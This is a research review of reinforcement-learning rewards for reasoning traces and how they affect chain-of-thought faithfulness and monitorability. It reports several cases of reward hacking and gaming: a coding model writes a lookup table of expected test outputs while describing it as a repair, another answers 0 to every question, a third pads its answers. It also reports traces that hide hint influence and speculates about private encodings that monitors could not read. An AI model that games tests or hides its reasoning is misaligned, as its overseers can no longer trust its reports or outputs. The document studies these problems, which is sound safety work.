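| CoT Gradient | Only trace tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights |
| FACT | Training disturbs the model's representation of the prompt, so that relying on it works less well |

After training, the policy can still use the prompt directly. The methods need no outside grader, though the evaluation uses other models.

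In the first experiment, a small Gemma model learned arithmetic from questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, the model reached about 75 per cent accuracy as it increasingly followed the guess, but its traces seldom contained the guessed number. All four methods made the number appear more often, and CoT Gradient also led the model to answer correctly more often when the guess was wrong.

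Mentioning the number is a weak test, because a model that calculates the correct answer will also write the number when the guess is right. The researchers therefore added a stronger test, in which they changed the number either in the prompt or in the trace and measured which change affected the answer probabilities more. With ordinary GRPO, the change in the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the change in the trace had a similar or larger effect.

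In the second experiment, models repaired faulty code. The reward depended on tests that the model could see, so it could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Models trained with every method learned to do this, passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. After ordinary GRPO, the traces almost never revealed the table. They revealed it much more often after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, but not with the gradient mask. The same pattern appeared in a 12-billion-parameter model.

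A trace can show the table and still describe it dishonestly. One CoT Gradient trace listed supposed problems with the code, introduced "a corrected version", and then wrote out the table. A reader who understands the code could spot the cheating, but the explanation presents it as a repair.

The paper also proposes gradient-based measures of faithfulness, which estimate how strongly a small change to each token would affect the answer. A model scores higher when the trace accounts for a larger share of this effect. They correctly ranked Qwen3-8B above a DeepSeek model that acknowledged hints less often, but one comparison between two models is weak evidence that the measures work. A measure based on removing the trace incorrectly ranked the DeepSeek model higher. The gradient-based measures also add up the effects of all trace tokens, so a longer trace could score higher without each token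 mattering more.

In the final experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then answered 1,000 others with wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary GRPO in accuracy without hints, and both models followed the wrong hints about equally often. As ordinary GRPO training continued, the model mentioned the hints it followed less and less in its traces. With CoT Gradient, about 90 per cent of the traces in which the model followed a hint still contained the hint's value, and explicit acknowledgements remained stable. The researchers did not test the two masks because they required too much computation at this scale.

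## What happens when the model's own confidence is the reward?

A program can also use the policy's own probabilities as the reward, without altering the trace, the prompt or the activations. Some of these rewards measure the probability the policy assigns to the known correct answer after writing its trace. Others don't use a known answer, and reward the policy for being confident or for agreeing with itself, whether or not it is right.

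Researchers designed both kinds of reward mainly to improve accuracy where no program can check the answers or nobody has labelled them. Few of the experiments test faithfulness, so we have to infer the rewards' effect on it from their formulas, by looking at which traces get the highest reward when several lead to the same answer.

### VeriFree: the probability of a known answer

Outcome reward is hard to apply in fields such as law and medicine, where a correct answer can take many forms, so developers often use another model to compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that removes that model. The policy writes a trace, and a program attaches the reference answer in place of the policy's own. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer.

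The derivation starts from ordinary outcome reward. Let x be the question, z the trace, y the policy's answer and y* the reference answer. If only the exact reference answer counts as correct, then:

expected reward = average over traces z of [sum over answers y of p(y | x, z) × (1 if y = y*, otherwise 0)]

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for y*, which leaves:

expected reward = average over traces z of p(y* | x, z)

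VeriFree sets the reward for a reasoning trace to the probability the policy gives the reference answer after that trace, so the policy doesn't need to sample an answer. If that probability is 0.5, an outcome reward would be 1 for about half of the sampled answers and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree's reward is always 0.5. The average is the same, but VeriFree's training signal is less noisy.

The policy influences this average in two ways, because it determines both which traces appear and how probable the answer is after each one. The gradient, which gives the direction of the update, therefore has two terms:

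gradient = average over traces z of p(y* | x, z) × [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y* | x, z)]

The trace term makes a trace more likely in proportion to its reward. The answer term is supervised training on the reference answer, weighted by the same reward. In practice, VeriFree reduces the weight on the trace term by the average reward of the other traces for the same question. The table shows the weights for three invented traces for a question about apples, where the correct answer is 6.

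| Trace | Probability of 6 | Weight on the trace | Weight on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 6 | 0.9 | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| Breaks off halfway | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Derives 7 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, give the answer term a weight of 1 after every trace. With that weight, training on the last trace would teach the policy to derive 7 and answer 6. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages poor reasoning. LIFT created a similar mismatch when it attached correct answers to traces that led to other answers. VeriFree reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the answer term still has a weight of 0.1.

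VeriFree raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from 33.3 to 46.9 per cent. Training with a verifier model raised it to 47.0 per cent.

The reward depends on how probable the reference answer is, not on what made it probable. If a professor's correct hint already gives the answer a probability of 0.95, a careful derivation and an empty trace can both earn about 0.95. CIR and CRoS compare the full trace with an altered one to tell such cases apart, but VeriFree makes no comparison. If the hint is wrong, a trace in which the model openly defers to the professor makes the correct answer improbable and earns almost nothing. Training then discourages the model from following the hint but doesn't reward it for admitting the hint's influence.

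### Giving credit to individual words

A later method, *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026), tries to identify which parts of a trace deserve credit. It starts from the log-probability of the correct answer after the trace. It then compares the probability of each word in the trace when the prompt includes the correct answer with its probability under a frozen copy of the model that isn't given the answer. Words with a larger difference get more credit. Limits on this adjustment keep it from turning a trace's reward into a penalty, and training could become unstable without them.

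| Reward | Mathematics and science (average accuracy, %) | General knowledge (average accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Correct or incorrect | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0 | 37.0 |

More than half of GeneralThinker's lead over the plain log-probability reward in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. GeneralThinker solved 12 of them, compared with 8 for the plain reward. The evidence for word-level credit is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

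The method may also make the model's reasoning less faithful. Words that become more likely once the model has the answer are the words one would expect in a justification written to fit that answer. Piao and Park measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether such justifications became more common.

### Probabilistic Process Supervision

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) rewards individual steps by comparing them with a reference trace that the policy writes itself. Given the question and the correct answer, the policy produces several candidate traces. A program discards any with the wrong format and, from the rest, keeps the one after which the policy gives the correct answer the highest probability.

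The policy then attempts the question without seeing the answer, and a program divides each attempt into steps. After each step except the last, it calculates how much the attempt so far has raised the probability of the rest of the reference trace:

step reward = largest value, over all starting points in the reference trace, of [log p(rest of reference | question, attempt so far) − log p(rest of reference | question, masked attempt)]

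Suppose the rest of the reference trace has a log-probability of −20 after the first three steps of an attempt, and −26 when the program masks those steps. The reward for the third step is the difference, 6, unless another starting point in the reference trace gives a larger one. The reward for the last step is the log-probability of the correct answer after the whole attempt. A weighted average combines these rewards, with later steps counting more so that the policy can recover from an early mistake.

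Zhong and colleagues call the result the Path Faithfulness Reward, but it measures faithfulness to the reference trace rather than to the process that produced the answer. The policy already knew the answer when it wrote the reference trace, so that trace is a rationalisation. An attempt that reaches the answer by a different but sound route may score poorly, and one that follows the expected steps can score well even if a hint decided the answer.

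The confidence reward also applies only when every attempt at a question fails. If any attempt succeeds, the method uses ordinary outcome reward for all the attempts, so a rationalised trace can still earn full credit.

When all attempts do fail, the formula scores each trace by how well it supports the correct answer and ignores the answer that the policy gave. If the correct answer is 6, a trace that derives 6 but then answers 7 would earn more than a trace that derives 7 and answers 7. As published, the GRPO update applies this reward to every token, including the wrong answer, so it could reinforce the mismatch. Zhong and colleagues report better results than other methods on reading comprehension and medical questions, but their main measures compare only final answers.

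### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, dropped the known answer altogether. Their method, Intuitor, replaces the outcome reward in GRPO with the policy's confidence in the text it has written, which they measure as self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over all tokens of KL(uniform distribution, policy's distribution for the next token)

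Self-certainty is 0 when the policy gives every possible next token the same probability (a uniform distribution), and it rises as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens. In a hypothetical vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

Zhao and colleagues trained small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with seven rollouts per problem. The current policy computed the score in the main runs, which they compared with using a fixed scorer. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B.

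| Reward | School mathematics (%) | Competition mathematics (%) | Writing code (%) | Predicting code output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor scored within a few points of training with outcome reward in mathematics and beat it on code, although it had trained on neither answers nor code. Some of these gains may come from tidier output rather than better reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B often produced repetitive text and solved 0.2 per cent of the school problems, compared with 71.1 per cent afterwards.

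Intuitor also lengthened the larger model's traces more than outcome reward did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a policy can raise its confidence in its answer by writing out more detailed steps. Those steps could be the reasoning that produced the answer, but they could equally be a fluent argument for an answer the policy had already chosen. Self-certainty averages over every token and does not compare the trace with the answer, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

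### Majority voting

A majority-vote reward treats the policy's most common answer as correct. The policy answers a question several times, and each rollout earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. In the invented example below, four of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, three are right, and one gives a different wrong answer.

| Answer | Rollouts | Vote reward | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from outcome reward |
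|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 4 | 1 | +1 | −0.77 |
| B (right) | 3 | 0 | −1 | +1.29 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.77 |

GRPO then makes the shared wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when this repeats. Training to the optimum on one vote would multiply the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the vote. If β is 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95 over three rounds. Real updates move only part of the way to the optimum, but as long as the same answer keeps winning, the policy ends up giving it every time.

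The same analysis implies that training doesn't change the relative probabilities of the traces that lead to the winning answer. If a sound derivation was twice as common as a rationalisation before training, it stays twice as common. The vote therefore changes which answers the policy gives, but not how often the reasoning behind the winning answer is faithful.

### CoVo: rewarding traces that settle early

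Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a policy could cheat a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Their alternative, CoVo, looks at how the policy's preferred answer changes as it reads its trace. The policy first answers a question several times, which produces a set of candidate answers. A program then cuts each trace at every step, starting before any reasoning, and checks which candidate the policy finds most probable. Two numbers describe the result:

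- **Consistency** is the share of these points at which the trace's own final answer is the most probable.
- **Volatility** is the position of the last point at which another answer is more probable, as a share of the number of points.

Suppose a trace has five points, numbered 0 to 4, and its final answer leads only from point 2 onwards. Consistency is then 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and volatility is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. In the experiments, correct traces usually moved towards their final answer early and stayed there, while incorrect ones fluctuated for longer.

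CoVo turns each trace into an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility in radians. To get the reward, it adds up the arrows for all traces with the same final answer and divides the length of the sum by the number of traces. Zhang and colleagues intend this to reward high consistency and low volatility, but volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between traces. Two traces, each with a consistency of 0.8, receive a reward of 0.8 whether both have a volatility of 0.2 or both have a volatility of 0.8. If one has a volatility of 0.2 and the other 0.8, the reward falls to about 0.76.

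A separate curiosity bonus rewards less predictable steps, to keep the policy from writing the same trace every time. With both parts, CoVo raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on competition mathematics from 65.4 to 68.2 per cent. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2 per cent, compared with 51.8 when trained with GRPO using correct answers.

CoVo works against the dependence rewards and ProFIL because it rewards consistency. A policy whose answer is fixed before it starts to reason has perfect consistency, yet its trace is the most likely to be a justification after the fact. A trace that explores a wrong idea and corrects it late has low consistency. Early agreement with the final answer may be a reasonable sign that the answer is right, but it is poor evidence that the reasoning produced it.

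### How training without an anchor collapses

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems to see how long rewards based on the model's own confidence keep working. At first, training on majority-vote rewards matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning four training settings across five rewards usually changed when the decline began but did not prevent it. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

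The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty or majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became very short |
| Average confidence per token, measured in two ways | Responses filled up with repeated text |

Rewarding a policy for the probability of its own response favors short responses, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores about 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length, but the policy can then raise its score by repeating text that it can easily predict. Both shortcuts produce traces with less information about how the policy reached its answer. He and colleagues also mention earlier work that found such training suppresses the uncertain linking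 words that support reasoning. Readers of the trace rely on the same words to see where the model was uncertain or revised its reasoning.

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. Its most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

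### A correct trace followed by 0

The shortcut that Zhang and colleagues had warned about appeared in a later experiment. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model answered every question with 0.

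The traces could still reach the correct result after the answers had collapsed. For a question about making a sucrose solution of a given strength, the trace correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, but the model answered 0. Another question asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance proportional to its speed, with constant k. The trace reached the correct formula, τ₀/k, but the model again answered 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because every other rollout for the same question also answered 0.

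These two examples are direct evidence that training on a self-computed reward can make a model's final answer differ from the result in its trace. The reward came from a vote that counted only final answers, so the policy could maximise it by changing its last few tokens and leaving its reasoning alone. Someone who read only the traces would have expected a competent model. Rahman and colleagues print only these two examples and don't count how many traces contained the right result, so we can't tell how often this happened.

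GRPO's rewards can't move the model out of this state, because identical rewards cancel out. Only a weak penalty for moving away from the original model still pushes against the shortcut. Training with an anchored reward like VeriFree's would not have settled there, because VeriFree gives a low reward whenever the policy assigns the reference answer a low probability. A dependence reward would also have detected the problem, since no change to the trace would have changed the answer from 0.

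In the same study, self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. On both mathematics and science questions, majority voting gave lasting improvements only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra training on mathematical text.

### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

If voting only amplifies what a model already believes, it is hard to see why it works. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the explanation requires looking at many questions together. A training step combines the updates from many questions and applies them to the same weights. In their measurements, a question's own update accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself, and matters only if the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction.

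To test this, Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the update from majority voting and the update from correct answers. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Batches are noisy, so even two updates based on correct answers had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different questions. After correction for this noise, the cosine between the two kinds of update was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

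They then compared rewards with different kinds of error on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward (%) | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Correct answers, with random errors | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Correct answers, with errors that depend on length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |
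| Response length | – | −0.415 |

Random errors cancelled out, whereas the same number of errors based on length almost destroyed the signal. Self-certainty falls short because it consistently errs in favour of confident text, whatever the question. On two Llama models, its cosine was below 0.8 even after adjusting for length. (Sampling noise can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

This helps explain how training on one problem can fix another. In one training run, the model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems that it never trained on. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling would produce by chance. Similarly, He and colleagues found that training on problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong corrected the model on two other problems.

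It may also explain the model that answered 0 to every question. An error can hardly be more consistent than that, so nothing cancels it out. How the model went from making scattered errors to making the same error every time remains unexplained.

These results are not a strong defence of longer training. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model and analysed only its first 20 steps, whereas some of the collapses elsewhere came after hundreds. Errors from successive steps were already accumulating slightly faster than chance would predict. Training on correct answers also produced better results than training on majority votes. With 64 samples per problem, the majority answer was right on 84.5 per cent of competition problems after training on correct answers, compared with 77.2 per cent after training on majority votes and 74.7 per cent before training.

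The comparison of updates also leaves out questions that every rollout got right or every rollout got wrong, which were 92 of 256 for Qwen3-4B. Rewards based on the correct answers give no signal on these questions, but majority-vote rewards often do, and when every rollout is wrong they can only reinforce a mistake. The full majority-vote update may therefore differ more from the update based on correct answers than the cosines indicate.

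Even if the two updates were identical, majority voting would only be as good for faithfulness as outcome reward.

### When these rewards help

Unanchored rewards work best when a model's confident answers are usually right. He et al. propose a way to check this. They train a model on majority votes and record the step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards match those for correct answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach this point also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The check required no labels and used less than a fifth of the tokens that ordinary training would have needed.

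Majority-vote training also depends on the amount of data. It stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 AMC23 problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a different competition. With 32 training problems, accuracy on other problems improved even when nearly all the initial votes were wrong. He and colleagues think that small datasets change the model only locally, and they measured much less drift from the original model with small datasets. Unanimous votes may also help keep the model stable, because training largely stops once they become common.

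Wilson and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They expect errors to cancel when the questions are new and varied, and to build up when the model sees the same questions repeatedly. Both recommendations could be right for different purposes, since a small dataset limits how much a model can go wrong but probably also how much it can learn. Nobody has compared the two recommendations in one experiment.

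A model's training before reinforcement learning seems to matter more than either. Rahman and colleagues took a small Llama model that had failed to improve under majority voting and first fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems. The model then improved under majority voting if the examples included full reasoning traces, but not if they contained only the final solutions. Additional pre-training on mathematical text increased the benefit but could not replace the traces.

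Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to faithfulness. They had OpenAI's o3 judge whether each trace supported its answer, and models with more supported answers before and during training tended to improve more. This is a narrower property than faithfulness as used here. The loan model would probably have passed, because its arguments about expenses supported its verdicts even though nationality had decided them. The examples with traces also contained nearly four times as much text, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to their content alone. The result does suggest that a vote is safer when a model's answers already follow from its reasoning, but in this study that link came from the supervised examples, not from the reward.

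## Should the live model, a frozen copy, another model or nobody score the reasoning?

Majority voting has to use the current ("live") policy, because the votes are its latest answers. Most other self-computed rewards allow a choice of scorer. The probability of an answer after a reasoning trace can come from the live policy, a frozen copy of it or another model. The reward can also leave the trace out. The formula may be the same for all three scorers, but the result means something different for each.

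| Scorer | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Live policy | Whether the trace affects the model as it is now | Its standard changes with every update, and it shares the policy's errors |
| Frozen copy | Whether the trace would affect the model as it was before training | It describes outdated behaviour, and its flaws stay in place for the policy to exploit |
| Another model | Whether a different reader can follow the trace | It cannot see what produced the answer, and it may share the policy's blind spots |
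| Nobody | Nothing during training, although people and monitors can still read the traces | Unfaithful traces go uncorrected |

### A moving standard or an outdated one

In an invented example, a professor favours B, and the policy initially gives B a probability of 0.9 with or without its derivation. Training then teaches the policy to disregard professors' opinions, so the probability without the derivation falls to 0.3, while the probability with it stays at 0.9. A dependence reward based on log-probabilities would be log(0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 1.10 if computed with the live policy, but log(0.9 ÷ 0.9) = 0 if computed with the frozen copy, even though the policy now depends on the derivation. Conversely, if the policy stopped using its traces but the frozen copy's answers still depended on them, the reward computed with the frozen copy would stay high.

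CRoS takes this risk with its frozen scorer, as does ProFIL with its frozen probe, although ProFIL's measurements changed little with a new probe.

A live scorer stays up to date, but its scores are hard to compare over time. If the average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the traces may have improved or the scorer may have become more lenient. Under GRPO, the advantages stay the same if the scorer becomes equally lenient towards every rollout, but they change if it becomes more lenient towards one kind of trace. Developers could check whether the scorer has become more lenient by saving some traces from early in training and scoring them again later.

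### Intuitor's comparison of live and frozen scoring

Zhao and colleagues, who developed Intuitor, trained one policy on self-certainty scores from the live policy and another on scores from a fixed copy of the base model, with 224 responses per update.

Training stayed stable with the live scorer but failed at around step 100 with the fixed one. With the fixed scorer, the policy learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

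The trick probably worked because self-certainty is an average over all tokens. Suppose a 200-token response has an average self-certainty of 15, and the policy adds 200 tokens of easy working that average 25. The overall average rises to 20, although the original answer is no better.

It is less clear why the live scorer prevented this. Zhao and colleagues credit the reward changing along with the policy, but a live policy would presumably be confident about an easy solved problem too. The live policy may have become more confident about everything it wrote, so that easy padding no longer stood out, but the comparison doesn't test this.

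They also checked whether the live score still tracked correctness. On competition mathematics problems, self-certainty distinguished correct from incorrect answers better in the Intuitor-trained policy than in a policy trained on correct answers. This is reasonable evidence against reward hacking in this run, though it concerns accuracy, not faithfulness.

It also matters whether the score is used as a reward or as a loss. When Zhao and colleagues optimised self-certainty as a loss, the policy exploited it and performance collapsed, even though the same score worked as a reward in GRPO. A reward only determines how strongly to reinforce a response the policy has already sampled, whereas a loss lets training adjust the weights in whatever direction raises the score fastest, including by making the model more confident about everything. Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization also puts a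 self-computed score in the loss, which may be one reason its results got worse when that score was weighted heavily.

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that live scoring prevents exploitation is too general. Majority voting is always live, yet it led Rahman and colleagues' model to answer 0 to every question. The scorer had changed together with the policy, so it rewarded those answers. A frozen copy voting on the same questions would still have given other answers, so the policy's zeros would have received little reward.

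A compromise is to replace the frozen copy periodically. Zhao and colleagues expect larger training runs to need this or a mixture of live and fixed scoring, but they do not report how often to replace the copy. Frequent replacement gives the policy less time to exploit any one copy, but makes it harder to notice that the scoring standard has changed.

### Another model and shared blind spots

If the aim is legibility, some other reader has to try the trace, as REMUL's listeners do.

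Another model is useful as a check only if its mistakes differ from the policy's. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models favour their own outputs when they act as judges. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries. The models then scored all 5,364 responses on six qualities, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people also scored every response.

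The human scores are needed because a judge may rate its own answers highly simply because they are better. Leaving out some adjustments, the statistical model was:

judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the response) + λ (if a relative of the judge wrote it)

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is the extra credit it gives its own responses, and λ is the extra credit it gives to other models in its family. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two responses at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own response 0.65 and the other 0.40.

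The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses more harshly than other models'. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured responses from their own families, so a grader from the same family as the policy may not be independent of it, even if it is a different model.

The estimates depend on how well the human scores measure quality. All three people agreed 81 per cent of the time, but agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28. If the human scores missed real differences in quality, some justified credit could look like bias.

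Spiliopoulou and colleagues did not train any model on these judgements, and the effect on training is not obvious. If the policy is also the judge, a fixed bonus for its own work cancels out in GRPO, because every rollout gets it. Self-preference would distort training only if the judge scored some of its own rollouts higher than others for the wrong reasons. This could happen because, according to earlier work they cite, judges tend to give higher scores to text that is predictable to a language model. Self-certainty builds a similar preference into the reward without using the model as a judge.

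The bias would matter more in evaluation, where developers compare the policy with other models. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that a model checking another from the same family may have similar blind spots.

### Traces that only the model can use

If the policy scores its own reasoning, the reward might favour traces that influence its answer but make no sense to anyone else. A dependence reward does not require words to have their ordinary meaning, so a meaningless phrase that reliably leads the policy to answer B can score as well as an argument for B.

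The next table illustrates this with invented probabilities for answer B. The reward depends on how each probability compares with the probability without a trace.

| Trace | Live policy | Frozen copy | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A readable derivation of B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Maple, maple, so it follows" | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The live policy gives the derivation a reward of 1.10 and the maple trace 1.15, so GRPO would favour the maple trace. The frozen copy and the other model both give the derivation 1.04 and the maple trace 0.

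A frozen copy offers some protection that a live scorer doesn't, because it can't interpret a code that the policy developed after the copy was made. But it would still respond to any odd associations the model had before training, which another model might not share.

A private code could start by accident. Suppose "maple" appears in a few successful rollouts that answer B. GRPO usually reinforces the whole rollout, including the answer that follows the word, so the link between "maple" and B gets slightly stronger. The live scorer then gives more credit to traces containing the word.

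There are also reasons to think this would be rare. The policy starts with the ordinary meanings of words, and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already samples. A useful code would have to work across many questions, as ordinary language already does. Many training runs also penalise the policy for moving away from the original model.

Zhao and colleagues come close to describing the concern when they write that Intuitor encourages traces "that the model itself can better understand". They base this on ten randomly chosen programming questions, which they tracked through a training run on code. The model first learned to write valid code and later began to explain its approach in ordinary language before the code. The added reasoning was readable, so it was not in a private language. The larger model's score on general instructions also rose from 3.7 to 7.1 per cent after Intuitor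 training on mathematics, with GPT-4.1 judging its responses against a reference model's. Neither result measures whether the traces helped the policy more than they would help another reader.

Experiments on other rewards give mixed hints. When Yu and colleagues rewarded CIR using the policy's own probabilities, the traces also became easier for a separate verifier to use, whereas a private code would have made them harder to use. One of their trained models filled its trace with 39 unexplained numbers, but they did not test whether the model was using them. REMUL lost most of its improvement in hint citation when all the listeners were copies of the speaker's own model. That could mean copies share a way of reading, but the change also reduced the variety of listeners.

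None of these experiments shows a policy developing a private meaning under a self-computed reward. A direct test would be to give the same traces to the policy and to an unrelated model of similar ability throughout training. If the traces became steadily more useful to the policy but not to the other model, that would be good evidence that some of their meaning was private.

### The case for leaving traces ungraded

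Penalising a model for what its reasoning trace reveals can teach it to reveal less, so OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure to traces.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also recommends that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. A grader can still penalise cheating found in the model's actions or output.

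In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere argued more broadly for protecting reasoning traces as evidence. As Mediafax's *Oamenii de știință trag un semnal de alarmă* reported, they warned that nothing guarantees traces will stay as revealing as they are now, and urged researchers to study how to preserve this. They also suggested using other models to examine the reasoning. Their argument is compatible with reading traces closely.

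Developers can measure reasoning traces that they don't grade in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. These measurements stay out of the reward, so the policy does not learn from them directly. The scores could still influence it indirectly if developers repeatedly used them to change the training or choose between versions of a model, but this pressure would be much weaker than a reward on every rollout.

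Keeping traces away from graders has proved difficult. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders saw traces in some training runs for released models, despite a company policy against it. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI used a new automated system to find the problem.

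Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of reasoning traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6 traces, mostly near the end of training.

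OpenAI's analysis found no clear loss of monitorability in its affected models, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. This suggests limited grading of the reasoning does not necessarily make it harder to monitor. But OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough grading pressure to reduce monitorability. The accident is also a poor test of deliberately training the reasoning, because the graders were meant to judge something else.

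The main weakness of having nobody score the reasoning is that traces can become less useful anyway. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's research on two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models that were better at predicting text before reinforcement learning were also better at reasoning without a trace, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace. Both measures are imperfect, but they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor.

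Leaving traces alone would then slow the decline at best. It also gives developers no way to correct traces that were never faithful, like those of the loan model.

Developers can improve traces before reinforcement learning and then leave them ungraded, as in verbalization fine-tuning. There, the model's admissions became more common but less informative during reinforcement learning, so starting with good examples does not guarantee that traces will stay good.

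### Do dependence and self-report rewards escape the objection?

A dependence reward does not measure whether a trace discloses what influenced the answer. A trace that openly defers to a professor and one that invents a derivation can earn the same reward if the answer depends on them equally. The policy therefore has no direct incentive to either hide or admit the professor's influence.

These rewards don't penalise admissions, but they still influence what the model writes in its trace. CIR training made traces much shorter, and the adding-mistakes reward discouraged self-correction. In both cases, readers lost useful evidence even though no grader had penalised it.

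Whether OpenAI's advice covers such rewards depends on the version. The 2026 guideline, as The Indian Express describes it, is about what automated graders can see, and a program that cuts or shuffles a trace and records probabilities is not clearly a grader in that sense. The 2025 advice is about strong pressure applied directly to traces, which would include any dependence reward with a large weight. But OpenAI hoped that future research would find ways to optimise traces without teaching models to hide their intentions, which leaves room for experiments with these rewards.

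The objection applies less to self-report rewards. They depend on whether the report matches the model's behaviour, so the model loses reward by hiding an influence, provided that the label is right and no other part of the reward penalises the admission. This holds only for the influences that the program tests. For example, a reward for reporting a user's suggestions gives the model no incentive to report a flaw it found in the task.

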